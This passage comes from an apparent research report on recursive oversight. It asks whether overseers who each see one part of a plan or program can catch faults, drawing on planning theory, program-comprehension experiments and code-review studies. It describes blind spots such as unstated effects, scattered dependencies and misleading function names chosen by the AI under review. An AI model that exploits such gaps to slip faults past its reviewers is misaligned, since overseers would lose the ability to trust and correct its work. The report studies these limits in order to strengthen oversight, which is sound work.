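The position of the links matters more than their number. A plan in which 80 parts depend only on one central part has 80 links but a treewidth of 1. But according to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012), if links fall at random, treewidth almost always grows in proportion to the number of parts once the links per part exceed a certain number. Extra dimensions also increase treewidth. *The limited blessing of low dimensionality* (2016) gives the treewidth of a three-dimensional grid as roughly the square of its side, so a plan with ten teams, ten sites and ten weeks could have a treewidth of around 100.

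*The limited blessing of low dimensionality* also includes a theorem that no general method can bring the exponent far below the treewidth in the worst case, unless the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, is false. Low treewidth isn't always enough to make checking practical. If the central part is a laboratory timetable, it has thousands of possible states instead of three, which makes *d* large. *Threshold Treewidth and Hypertree Width* deals with this by looking for arrangements in which each group contains only a few parts with that many states.

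Questions about what could happen require this much work. If the plan fixes every date and somebody has listed the links, an overseer can check the grid by examining its 144 links one at a time. Clustering software can look for ways to group the parts so that few links run between groups, but it also needs a list of the links.

### Subgoals that interfere

Researchers in automated planning have long studied what happens when a planner splits a goal into subgoals. The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle from the 1970s, shows how the subgoals can interfere with each other. Blocks A and B sit on a table, and block C sits on A. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, so the obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

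If the arm starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move. But C is still on top of A, so the arm has to take B off C before it can free A. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first and third moves serve "A on B", and the second serves "B on C".

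If a separate overseer checked each subgoal's plan, both would correctly approve, since each plan works from the starting position. But the plans fail when joined in either order. Anyone who followed the blocks through the joined plan would soon reach an impossible move, but each overseer was asked to check only one subgoal's plan.

In 1987 the AI researcher Richard Korf distinguished subgoals by how they interact. Subgoals are *independent* if every action affects progress toward only one of them. Separate overseers can then judge the plan for each subgoal, and the planner can combine the plans in any order. Subgoals are *serializable* if the planner can achieve them one at a time in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. Each overseer then also needs a list of the earlier subgoals that must stay achieved. Whether an order works can depend on how the planner achieves each subgoal.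 In the blocks example, achieving "B on C" first works if the arm has already moved C to the table, but that subgoal gives the planner no reason to move C.

When subgoals are non-serializable, the planner has to temporarily undo subgoals it has already achieved. People who solve a Rubik's Cube piece by piece usually disturb pieces that are already in place and then restore them. An overseer who rejected every plan that undid earlier work would reject these good solutions. Korf's remedy was to treat a sequence of moves as one large move and consider only its net effect. An overseer can do the same if the sequence fits within the view limit and nothing else depends on the pieces while they are out of place.

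Planners also split work by level of detail, choosing an outline first and filling it in later. In the early 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied when this is safe. A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the problem can be solved, every outline that works at the upper level can be filled in to make a complete plan. An overseer who approves an outline then knows that the details won't force anyone to abandon it. The product launch lacks this property if its outline leaves out the laboratory, since there may be no way to fit both teams' schedules around the laboratory's. Even when the property holds, somebody still has to check the details the planner chose.

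### Plans that state their own links

Checking a plan part by part is easier when the plan lists what each step needs and what it changes. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a valid plan. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *effects*, which it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A checker can therefore read an ordered plan once, updating a description of the world after each action. Overseers could each check a consecutive section if they passed this description on to the next overseer, but in a large plan the description may exceed the view limit.

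Planners can avoid passing on the whole description by recording *causal links*. A causal link is a record that one step supplies a condition that a later step needs. For instance, moving C off A supplies the condition "A is clear" for the step that puts A on B. Another step *threatens* the link if it makes the condition false and could happen between those two steps. The planner removes the threat by scheduling the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that needs it.

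This works even for a *partial-order plan*, which fixes the order of two steps only when their order matters. If the plan has *n* steps and *L* causal links, it takes at most *nL* local checks to determine whether any step could make a link's condition false at the wrong time. The checker must also confirm that a link supplies every precondition and every part of the goal, that each supplier has the stated effect and comes first, and that the ordering contains no cycle.

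Ignoring conditions about the table, the blocks puzzle has three moves with two preconditions each and a goal with two parts, so there are only eight links and at most 24 checks for threats. Two of these checks reveal a threat. Putting B on C would cover C before the arm had picked it up, so C must move first. Putting A on B would cover B before the arm had picked it up, so B must go onto C before A goes onto B. The correct order is therefore to move C, put B on C, and then put A on B.

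A plan with 200 steps and 600 links would need up to 120,000 checks, which a program can do easily. No overseer has to understand the whole plan, because the links specify which conditions each step must not change. The planner supplies them as a small certificate with the plan.

This works only if the plan states every effect. When the agent canceled a cheap software tool, it broke another tool's connection. If the plan lists only "saves $40 a month" as the effect of canceling, every check passes, and checking part by part again misses the link between the two tools.

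*World of Workflows* (2026) provides some evidence that hidden effects are a problem. It tested whether language models could tell when actions in a business software system broke a rule. The models often missed violations when they saw only the actions and the tools' responses, which leave out many of the resulting database changes. When they also saw audit logs of those changes, they tended to be very accurate on records with a single violation. They did worse on compound violations, perhaps partly because those records were longer, averaging 109,000 tokens compared with 53,000 for single violations. Showing an overseer every effect can therefore make the view limit a problem.

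Some current systems use stated conditions to check language models' plans. *SAGE* (2026) uses about 250 lines of handwritten rules to check plans for a simulated household. One rule is that an agent must have found an object before opening it or switching it on. The checker needs no language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. *Soteria* (2026) uses an automated verifier to show that a plan meets every tool's preconditions, cannot get stuck and follows the stated policies. When the plan contains a sub-plan, the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract, meaning what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterward. This is judging by interface, as this report uses the term. Someone must write correct contracts and policies, which is much easier for a fixed set of software tools than for a product launch.

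### How well do models check long plans?

These formal results describe idealized plans, not experiments with overseers. Most real plans are written in ordinary language and leave many effects unstated, so people or language models would have to do at least some of the local checks. Recent tests suggest models are better at some of these checks than at others.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Two separate abilities explained the scores better than one. The first is answering local questions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it changes, and checking whether a given plan reaches its goal. The second is working out whether any sequence of actions could reach a certain state, and which facts must become true in every successful plan. Larger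 models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. Letting the models keep notes in files while they searched usually didn't help either.

This is encouraging for checking causal links, which mostly requires the first ability. But an overseer checking whether an agent could ever reach a dangerous state needs the second. The strongest current models are far more capable than those in the test and may well have improved at both.

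How a plan describes its effects also matters. Sarrof and colleagues distinguish plans in which every stated effect changes something. If nobody may switch on a lamp that is already on, a checker can tell whether it is on by counting how often the plan switches it on and off. If redundant switching is allowed, the counts can give the wrong answer, and the checker must find the last action that affected the lamp. They proved, under an idealized account of training, that transformers (the kind of network behind language models) can learn to check plans without redundant effects that are longer than any they trained on. They also proved that this fails for some plans with redundant effects, and for some whose effects depend on the current state.

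They then trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high on plans without redundant effects and fell with length on a task that allowed them. On a puzzle where pressing a light toggles it and its neighbors, the models did no better than chance. They checked longer plans perfectly when the puzzle was rewritten with a separate action for every on/off combination of the affected lights, but this required many more actions, with eight for a corner light alone. The models had to judge each plan immediately after reading it, so these limits may not apply to a model that can write down the state as it goes. Still, the result suggests that overseers could make checking easier by requiring plans in a suitable form.

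More constraints and more errors also make checking harder. *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) tested models on faulty delivery routes. The models were good at finding formatting errors and simple violations, but detection fell substantially as the constraints became more complex. It also fell as the number of errors rose, in every version of the problem. This favors splitting a plan, since each piece should contain fewer errors, but only if each constraint stays within one piece.

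*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a model critic that found up to 90% of the faults in plans, and up to 100% of its objections were correct. Another method checks robot plans through a sliding window and worked best with windows of five actions. Such a window can catch a missing prerequisite nearby, but not a step that ruins something needed 50 actions later. The survey also covers *model checking*, which explores every state a plan could lead to, but none of the included studies used it on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions because the number of states grows too quickly.

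In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the work of research agents both piece by piece and as a whole. Judging piece by piece was better at finding local faults, such as stalled progress or evidence missing from an answer, while judging the whole was better at finding faults that depended on context, such as drifting off topic. The judges had no list of links to check. For work like that, an overseer who has the resources should probably do both.

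## How do programmers understand code that has no reading order?

Code rarely comes with a list of how its parts depend on each other, so anyone judging it has to work that out. Reading from the first line to the last is a poor way to do this. In 2015, Teresa Busjahn and colleagues tracked people's eye movements while they read short passages of ordinary text and short Java programs. Beginners read the code less linearly than the text, and experienced programmers read the code less linearly than beginners did. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how programmers decide where to look, and each has consequences for an overseer who sees only one part.

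### From the purpose down and from the code up

Ruven Brooks argued that programmers mostly work from the top down, a process Tiemens (1989) describes in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*. A reader guesses what the whole program does as soon as they know anything about it, often from the name alone. A guess such as "this program produces invoices" leads to narrower ones, such as "it sorts the customers somewhere", until one is specific enough to check. The reader then scans the code for a *beacon*, a visible detail that signals a familiar operation. For example, a pair of loops that compare two values and swap them is a beacon for sorting. When the reader finds the beacon, they count those lines as explained and go back to another guess. They understand the program completely once every guess matches some code and every line has an explanation.

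An overseer who has one file and no idea what the program is for can't begin this way. A short description of the program would fix that, but it would also shape how the overseer reads the file. Tiemens notes that readers rarely think of many alternative guesses. When the code doesn't fit their guess, they usually try to reinterpret the code before they give up the guess. *Extended Online Appendix*, a table of research on program comprehension, summarizes a 1991 experiment in which false beacons tended to mislead programmers about what a program did. So if a function is named as a password check and its code looks roughly like one, an overseer may well stop checking. This is a bigger worry when the AI system under review chose the names.

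Readers can't settle some guesses about a program by reading only one part of it. Tiemens gives the example of a variable called PI that should always hold 3.1415. In Pascal, a programmer can declare it a constant, and a reader who sees that line knows the value never changes. In COBOL, the reader had to confirm that no line anywhere in the program changed it. The Pascal declaration is an interface that the computer enforces, so an overseer doesn't have to read the rest of the code to check this.

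Nancy Pennington's experiments suggested that programmers understand code from the bottom up, starting with the order of its steps. In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) gave 80 professional programmers short pieces of code, then asked whether particular lines had been in them. If a programmer stores two lines in memory as one unit, seeing the first should speed up recognition of the second. The results suggested that the units were steps, loops and branches, rather than groups of lines that serve the same goal. In a second study, 40 professionals studied and modified a longer program. They also began with the order of the steps, but the purpose of the code may have become more prominent later, depending on their task.

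Pennington also drew four diagrams of one 15-line program that calculates the average size of clients' orders. One shows the program's goals, and the others show how its data moves, the order of its steps and the conditions that trigger each action. Each diagram makes some relations obvious and hides others. For example, line 2 sets a total to zero, line 13 adds each order to it, and line 7 divides it by the number of clients. These lines all serve one goal, but line 13 is in a loop that doesn't include the other two. An overseer who received only the loop could correctly report that it adds up orders, but couldn't tell whether the total had started at zero.

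Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, compared six models of comprehension and found that no earlier model explained everything programmers do. Their own model combines bottom-up and top-down comprehension. A programmer reading unfamiliar code line by line might notice a beacon that suggests sorting, guess that the program needs sorted data, and search elsewhere for evidence. If the search leads to a section they don't recognize, they go back to reading line by line.

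A tree of overseers makes this kind of switching difficult. The overseer of the sorting function can guess why the program needs sorted data, but can't open the file that would show whether the guess is right. Letting overseers ask each other questions would help, but each question takes far longer than a glance at another file, so they will probably ask fewer than a programmer would.

### Plans scattered across a program

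The best evidence of what goes wrong comes from *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986), which uses "plan" to mean a technique for achieving a goal in code. To add up a list of numbers, for instance, a program sets a total to zero, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it to the total. Readers easily recognize this plan when its lines are next to each other. In a *delocalized plan*, the lines are scattered across the program.

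Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professional programmers, four of them experts, thinking aloud as they extended a small personnel database. The program had 15 routines and about 300 lines of Fortran. It came with an overview, a description of every routine, a chart of which routines called which, and a sample session. Some of the programmers said this documentation was better than usual. Their task was to let users restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session, and three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

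One programmer wrote the new RESTORE routine by adapting the existing DELETE routine, which contained this line:

`NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1`

The programmer looked up `NCHNGE` and learned that it held the number of changes to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line into RESTORE.

But the program counted changes for a reason that neither DELETE nor the documentation mentioned. At the end of the session, the main routine saved the database to a file only if `NCHNGE` was not zero. If a user deleted one record and then restored it, the data were the same as at the start and did not need saving. RESTORE should therefore have subtracted one from the counter, but the copied line added one, so the counter reached 2 and the program rewrote the whole file.

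This mistake only wastes time, but an overseer could easily have missed it. Someone checking RESTORE against DELETE and the documentation would have had the same information the programmer used, and would probably have made the same guess. The line that disproved the guess was in the main routine.

Another line in DELETE, `IREC = 0`, visibly puzzled four of the six programmers. `IREC` held the position of the current record, or zero if no such record existed. One experienced programmer immediately concluded that the record was gone, so the program should point to nothing. The line actually switched off a shortcut. When a user asked for the same person twice in a row, the program reused the previous position instead of searching again. Reusing it after a deletion would have been wrong. Because this programmer misunderstood the line, their version searched unnecessarily whenever a user restored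 a record right after deleting it. Another programmer was very confused by the line and traced the data forward until they found what it did.

Readers had the opposite problem with code that did the same job twice. The database could hold only a fixed number of records. The routine for creating records enforced this limit, and the routine for loading the saved file checked it again. Neither the program's author nor any of the readers noticed that the second check was redundant, since the program could never have saved too many records. Two overseers who each reviewed one routine would both have been right to report a sensible precaution. The second check may still be worth keeping, because it would matter if other software ever wrote to the file.

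Letovsky and Soloway thought that programmers accept an unverified assumption when it is plausible, looks unimportant and would take effort to check. They therefore wanted documentation to make checking easy. It should give each variable's goal as well as its contents, so the entry for `NCHNGE` would add that the program uses it to decide whether to save the file. A comment should mark any line that changes a variable for an unusual reason, such as `IREC = 0`. To expose duplicated work, the documentation should also have an entry for each plan, listing every place in the code that carries it out. Such entries would give an overseer much of the interface they need. The article leaves testing these ideas to future work, so it has stronger evidence that the errors occur than that the documentation would help.

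They doubted that proofs of correctness would fill this gap. A proof could establish that `IREC` is zero after the line runs, but the reader can already see that and wants to know why the line is there. Similarly, an overseer can learn from the contracts that some planning systems attach to sub-plans what will be true after a step, but not whether the step serves the purpose of the whole plan.

### What programmers choose to read

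In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) taped six experienced programmers extending a personnel database program that would have taken perhaps an hour to read in full. Some programmers read *systematically*, tracing data through the program to understand how it behaved overall. Others read *as needed*, studying only the parts that seemed relevant to the change. The systematic readers succeeded more often, and the researchers' explanation was that these programmers noticed how the code they were changing interacted with code elsewhere. The as-needed readers learned what the components were but not how they affected each other. The programmers had chosen their own strategies, though, so the more capable ones may simply have read more.

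Systematic reading seems to disappear quickly as programs grow. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave twelve experienced programmers a 636-line text formatter made up of a main program and 39 other routines. Each programmer made one of four changes, such as adding boldface or centering the page headers, and asked the experimenter for one piece of code or documentation at a time. The changes took 28 minutes on average.

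None of the programmers read the code systematically. On average they opened a fifth of the program's parts, containing less than a third of its lines, and nobody opened much more than half of the code. They chose what to open mostly by name. One programmer who had found a routine called `putfoot`, which printed the footer, correctly guessed there was also a `puthead`. They generally did well, but missed some interactions between distant parts of the code. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these interactions would have become obvious if the programmers had been able to run the modified program.

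On average, the programmers also never saw any mention of 24% of the routines, so they could not have asked about them. They could tell what was relevant from the specific change they had to make, whereas an overseer looking for any kind of fault has less guidance.

Programmers can come to understand code more broadly as they keep working on it. Corritore and Wiedenbeck (2000), in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, observed 30 professionals working on airline databases of about 800 lines in two sessions, seven to ten days apart. The programmers opened 75% of the files while first studying the program, 46% during one later change and 39% during the next. The share of documentation files they opened fell from 75% to 15%, but they still opened 55% of the files containing the working code. Corritore and Wiedenbeck concluded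 that the programmers built up a broad view over time. The experiment encouraged this by giving them half an hour to study the program before changing it. Still, a programmer who stays with the same code accumulates knowledge that recursive oversight would lose if it gave every part to a new overseer.

The largest program in these experiments had 3,600 lines. It was a library's lending system, written in Java and divided into 26 classes (a class groups data with the code that works on it). In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas asked 38 computer science students to remove every use of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and then to add borrowers' e-mail addresses. The students worked in a professional editor that could search the whole program.

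Karahasanović and colleagues counted 22 students as systematic because they read the code or documentation, or ran the program, to get an overview before changing anything. The other 16 started on the changes immediately. Sixteen of the 22 systematic students (73%) got both changes right, compared with eight of the other 16 (50%). The systematic students took longer on the first change (a median of 53 minutes, against 39) but less time on the second (59 against 70).

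With so few students, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. The time savings also varied between groups that worked under different conditions, such as thinking aloud, so Karahasanović and colleagues drew no conclusions about time. The standard for "systematic" was also much lower than in the earlier personnel database study, since a student could qualify by reading the class diagrams for a few minutes, without tracing any data through the program. If the result holds, it favors giving overseers an overview of the whole program, which takes much less work than having them read it all.

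The students' mistakes show which cross-links a search tool can find. Several students removed the ISBNs by searching for the word and deleting what they found. This was sensible, since nearly every relevant line contained "ISBN". But in 15 cases students removed too much or too little of the passage that let users search by title, author or ISBN, so finding the lines wasn't always enough. Adding e-mail addresses was harder by searching, because the program didn't contain any yet. Twelve students put the new data in the wrong class. Several also failed to make the program save the addresses, which required changes to the routines that read and wrote borrowers' records. A student who looked only at the form for entering a borrower's details would have had no reason to think of those routines.

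### One program, several structures

Better organization can bring scattered lines of code together. In 1972, David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. For example, "The cat sat" also appears as "cat sat the" and "sat the cat". The first design has a module for each step, such as reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and all of them depend on how the lines are stored in memory. The second design gives storage its own module, and the other modules can access the text only by calling it.

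Changing how the text is stored in memory requires changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas thought people could understand the first design only as a whole, but that this was not true of the second. The second is also better for oversight, because an overseer of the sorting module needs to know only what the storage module is specified to do. But an overseer who wants to follow one line of text from input to printout may prefer the first design, because each of its modules is one stage of that process.

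In 1999, Peri Tarr, Harold Ossher and colleagues named the general problem "the tyranny of the dominant decomposition". Programming languages generally make programmers choose one main way to divide the code, and whatever doesn't fit that division ends up scattered. Their example was a set of tools for working with simple expressions, such as sums. The code had a class for each kind of expression, and each class contained code to display that kind of expression, evaluate it and check it for errors. Someone who wanted to know whether the error checking worked had to read every class. Dividing the code by tool would put the error checking in one place but scatter the code for sums.

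Programmers call error checking a *cross-cutting concern* in such a program because it runs through many modules. Security, saving data and keeping logs are often cross-cutting too, and they include much of what an overseer of AI-written code would worry about. A flaw in how a program handles passwords may involve a line in the login page, one in the database code and one in the error log.

Overseers can use both divisions at once, as with the plan of 81 parts. Suppose a program has ten kinds of expression and ten tools, making 100 pieces of code. Ten overseers could each read everything about one kind of expression, while another ten each read everything about one tool. This doubles the reading, and one overseer sees both pieces in only 18% of the possible pairs, but those are probably the pairs most likely to matter. No overseer would read both the code that displays sums and the code that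 evaluates variables, so a fault involving the two could still be missed.

Programmers also divide code in their own ways to suit a question. In the early 1980s, Mark Weiser found evidence that programmers looking for a bug mentally assemble a *slice* of the program, which is all the lines that can affect a particular value, wherever they are. In Pennington's order program, a slice for the average over all clients would include lines from both the main sequence and the loop, but leave out the lines that count clients without orders. A slice is a good part to give an overseer because it follows the cross-links instead of cutting them. However, the overseer needs to know which value to ask about, and a slice of a large program can still exceed the view limit.

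### From 300 lines to a modern codebase

In their 1995 survey, Von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment on programs of more than 40,000 lines, and two on programs of between 900 and 40,000. A codebase today can have millions of lines. The finding that people read only what they think they need should hold more strongly at that size, since nobody has time to read it all. Koenemann and Robertson attributed the lack of systematic reading in their experiment to the size of the program, which had only 636 lines.

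The errors with `NCHNGE` would probably be rarer now. A modern editor can take a second to list every line that uses a variable, including the one in the main routine, so a programmer has less reason to guess. Links between pieces of code that share no name are still harder to find, as the students with the e-mail addresses discovered. Their inexperience may explain some of their mistakes, but experts made the same kind of wrong guess in the much smaller personnel database.

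This evidence applies less directly to language models. A current model can read any of these programs whole, and has no reason to skip a dull routine on page 12, so these experiments don't show that a model would miss the purpose of `NCHNGE` if it had all 300 lines. They are relevant when the codebase is too large for the model to view at once, or when someone deliberately gives it only a part. A coding agent that searches a large codebase for a name and opens the matching files also reads as needed, and can miss the same kinds of links.

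The human readers chose not to open the main routine, but an overseer who receives only DELETE can't open it. The overseer may at least know that information is missing. Four of the six programmers noticed that `IREC = 0` was odd, and the one who copied the `NCHNGE` line said aloud that they were guessing. If overseers had to report every line whose purpose they had guessed, someone with access to the other routines could check those guesses. That would probably have caught both errors, but not the duplicated check on the number of records, which made sense to everyone who read it.

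## Does splitting a large code change help its reviewers?

Programmers routinely judge code in parts through *code review*. A developer who wants to change a program sends the change to a colleague, who reads it, comments on problems, and approves it or asks for revisions. On GitHub, the developer submits the change as a *pull request*. The reviewer sees a *diff*, which lists the added and deleted lines in each file, with the files in alphabetical order. Reviewers can usually open the rest of the code, but they judge only the change.

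Programmers call a code change *tangled* when it serves several purposes, such as fixing a login bug, renaming some functions and updating the help page. *Atomizer* (Mao, 2026) cites estimates that between 11% and 40% of changes are tangled, and describes one that combined bug fixes with new features in 131 separate edits across 24 files. Dividing a tangled change by purpose is a mild version of what recursive oversight does, and researchers have tested it on people.

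### One pull request or two

The most direct test is *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), in which 28 developers reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files of a Pac-Man game. One part of the change gave an enemy new behavior. The other part moved a method that all the enemies used into their shared parent class. This was a *refactoring*, a reorganization of code that isn't meant to alter what the program does. Fourteen developers received both parts in one pull request, and the other fourteen received each part in its own pull request. Each group had six professionals, three doctoral students and five master's students. Everyone first learned the program by adding three features to it. The researchers had planted three bugs in the change, so the developers in each group could make up to 42 correct reports between them.

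| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False reports | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |
| Mean time to first bug | 5 min 49 s | 5 min 1 s | 0.79 |
| Mean further time to second bug | 4 min 23 s | 6 min 28 s | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the drop in false reports has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. In one false report, a reviewer of the combined change complained that only one enemy class used a certain method, when the others used it too. Splitting did not help reviewers find more bugs or finish faster. Both groups explained the change's purpose equally well, although reviewers of the split version rated it as better organized.

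Di Biase and colleagues list additional suggestions among the benefits of splitting, but the number of suggestions varied so much between reviewers that the difference could easily be chance. The result on false reports isn't strong either, because it rests on seven reports in total and the researchers didn't correct for making many comparisons. On the other hand, 28 people are too few to rule out a useful effect on the number of bugs found. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, students answered questions about a tangled change more accurately when it was split into separate groups, and took about as long.

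False reports may have fallen because reviewers of the split version looked at more code outside their part. In the screen recordings, they more often opened related classes to see how the rest of the program used the changed code. An overseer who receives only one part can't do that. Each reviewer in the experiment also received both parts, so one person could still see any link between them. Recursive oversight would often give the parts to two people.

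### Separating a tangled change automatically

If developers submit tangled changes, software can try to separate them. In 2015, Barnett and colleagues at Microsoft presented ClusterChanges, which groups edits by following *definition-use links*. If one edit defines a function and another calls it, the tool puts both in the same group, and it keeps following such links until no more edits join. This keeps some cross-linked edits together, but edits with one purpose don't always have such a link. For example, a bug fix and the help page that describes it may have no function in common.

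Later methods also use the purpose of the changes. The newest of these, described in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), uses one language model to look for explicit links in the code and another to look for implicit ones. The two models' initial answers differed on 49% of the changes. The published ratios imply that the method put about 72% of changed statements in the right group, compared with 50% for the best earlier specialized method and 7% for Barnett and colleagues' approach.

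Researchers commonly test tools that split code changes by merging several real changes and checking whether the tool recovers the originals. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, point out that the original grouping may not be the only reasonable one, and that the score doesn't measure whether each part works. In their example, a program looks up its storage method by name in a table. One edit replaces the table entry "local" with "sqlite", and another changes the default name from "local" to "sqlite". With either edit alone, the default name isn't in the table, so the program crashes when it loads, and a reviewer who saw only that edit would be judging a broken program.

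Jiang and colleagues' tool, RucTangle, has an AI agent divide the change into an ordered series of smaller ones. It applies them one at a time and checks that the project's tests can load after each step. If they can't, it tries a different order, then has the agent regroup the edits, and finally merges neighboring groups. They tried the tool on 131 changes written by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. Every series ran at every step, and the median series had eight parts. With four other methods, 21% to 37% of the series were broken at one or more steps.

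Running the code after each step takes little effort and can reveal some of the cross-links that a split has cut, but only those whose loss stops the program from loading. It would not have caught the programmer's mistake of copying the wrong `NCHNGE` line into RESTORE, because the program still ran.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a split history helps agents repair bugs. They collected 453 agent-written changes that had made working tests fail, and asked two other models to fix them. With RucTangle's history, success on a single attempt rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Of four further models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. RucTangle also told the agents which small change had probably caused the failure, so the split was not the only help. Histories from two other methods lacked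 this information and raised success by at most two percentage points. The repair agents also knew from the start which tests failed, whereas an overseer usually has to discover that there is a problem.

### Attention runs out

A long review can also fail because the reviewer gets tired. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, with one planted bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for some developers. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. It was found by 61% of reviewers when its file came first, but only 36% when it came last. The other bug was a missing `break` statement, which made the program run one instruction too many. Reviewers found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be chance.

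Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but about three quarters of the participants thought the position of the bugs had not affected them. So we can't rely on reviewers to notice when their attention has dropped.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it also fixed a bug in it. This measure is crude because the fix may be for a much older bug. The rate of missed bugs rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The pattern was clearer for comments, where the odds that any particular file received one fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request.

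Their results also give some reason not to split changes as finely as possible. Pull requests with two or three files had missed-bug rates above 60%, compared with 35% for those with ten files and over 59% for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. This is plausible, but small changes may also more often be hurried fixes to fragile code, and the study can't separate these explanations.

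AI tools make this problem worse by producing larger changes. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the volume of code at Salesforce rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time reviewers spent on the largest ones leveled off or fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them. Salesforce's new tool groups edits by purpose across files, so a change to the server appears beside the matching change to the user interface. *Scaling Code Reviews* gives no figures on whether reviewers now find more bugs.

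Google's developers avoid much of this by submitting small changes. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Google's practice as evidence that reviewers almost always work on very small sets of changes. The developer divides the work while still remembering which edits belong together, so nobody has to reconstruct the parts later. But a hundred small changes can each be sound and together produce a bad design, so somebody also has to look at the whole.

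The experiment with the Pac-Man game was a poor test of tiredness, because the change was short and the same people read both halves. For a change of 1,000 lines, separate overseers would each start fresh, which is an advantage of recursive oversight. However, they would have no memory of the other files, which they never saw. Baum and colleagues found that reviewers with a larger working memory were better at finding bugs scattered across the code, while memory mattered much less for other bugs.

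### What an AI reviewer needs to see

AI reviewers don't get tired the way people do, so developers can give them much more code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the diff with one that could also search the whole repository and run code. The reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company.

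The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These response rates are only a rough measure of accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same system, Trębacz (2025) recalled thinking a comment was wrong and finding out only after an hour of investigation that it was right. An overseer who combines reports from others has the same difficulty telling whether a comment is right, without having written the code.

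OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would keep reading its comments. In its view, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents, and the other terms are the time needed to check the comment and the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a comment has a 20% chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes another five minutes if it is wrong. It is worth making only if it would save more than 70 minutes when right. A comment about a possible security hole would easily save that much, but one about a minor inefficiency might not. An overseer looking for rare, disastrous faults should therefore report much weaker suspicions than a tool for everyday programming should.

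A reviewer can also make useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewing systems on 174 pull requests, each known to have introduced a bug. Model judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. How often authors act on comments is therefore a poor measure of what a reviewer misses.

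Extra context doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests and scored them against the problems that human reviewers had raised. The shortest prompt had the diff and a short summary, and fuller versions added selected surrounding code and then outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the shortest. Adding just the surrounding code lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.22 to 0.10 on bugs that depended on unchanged code in the same file, even though the addition was meant to help with those bugs.

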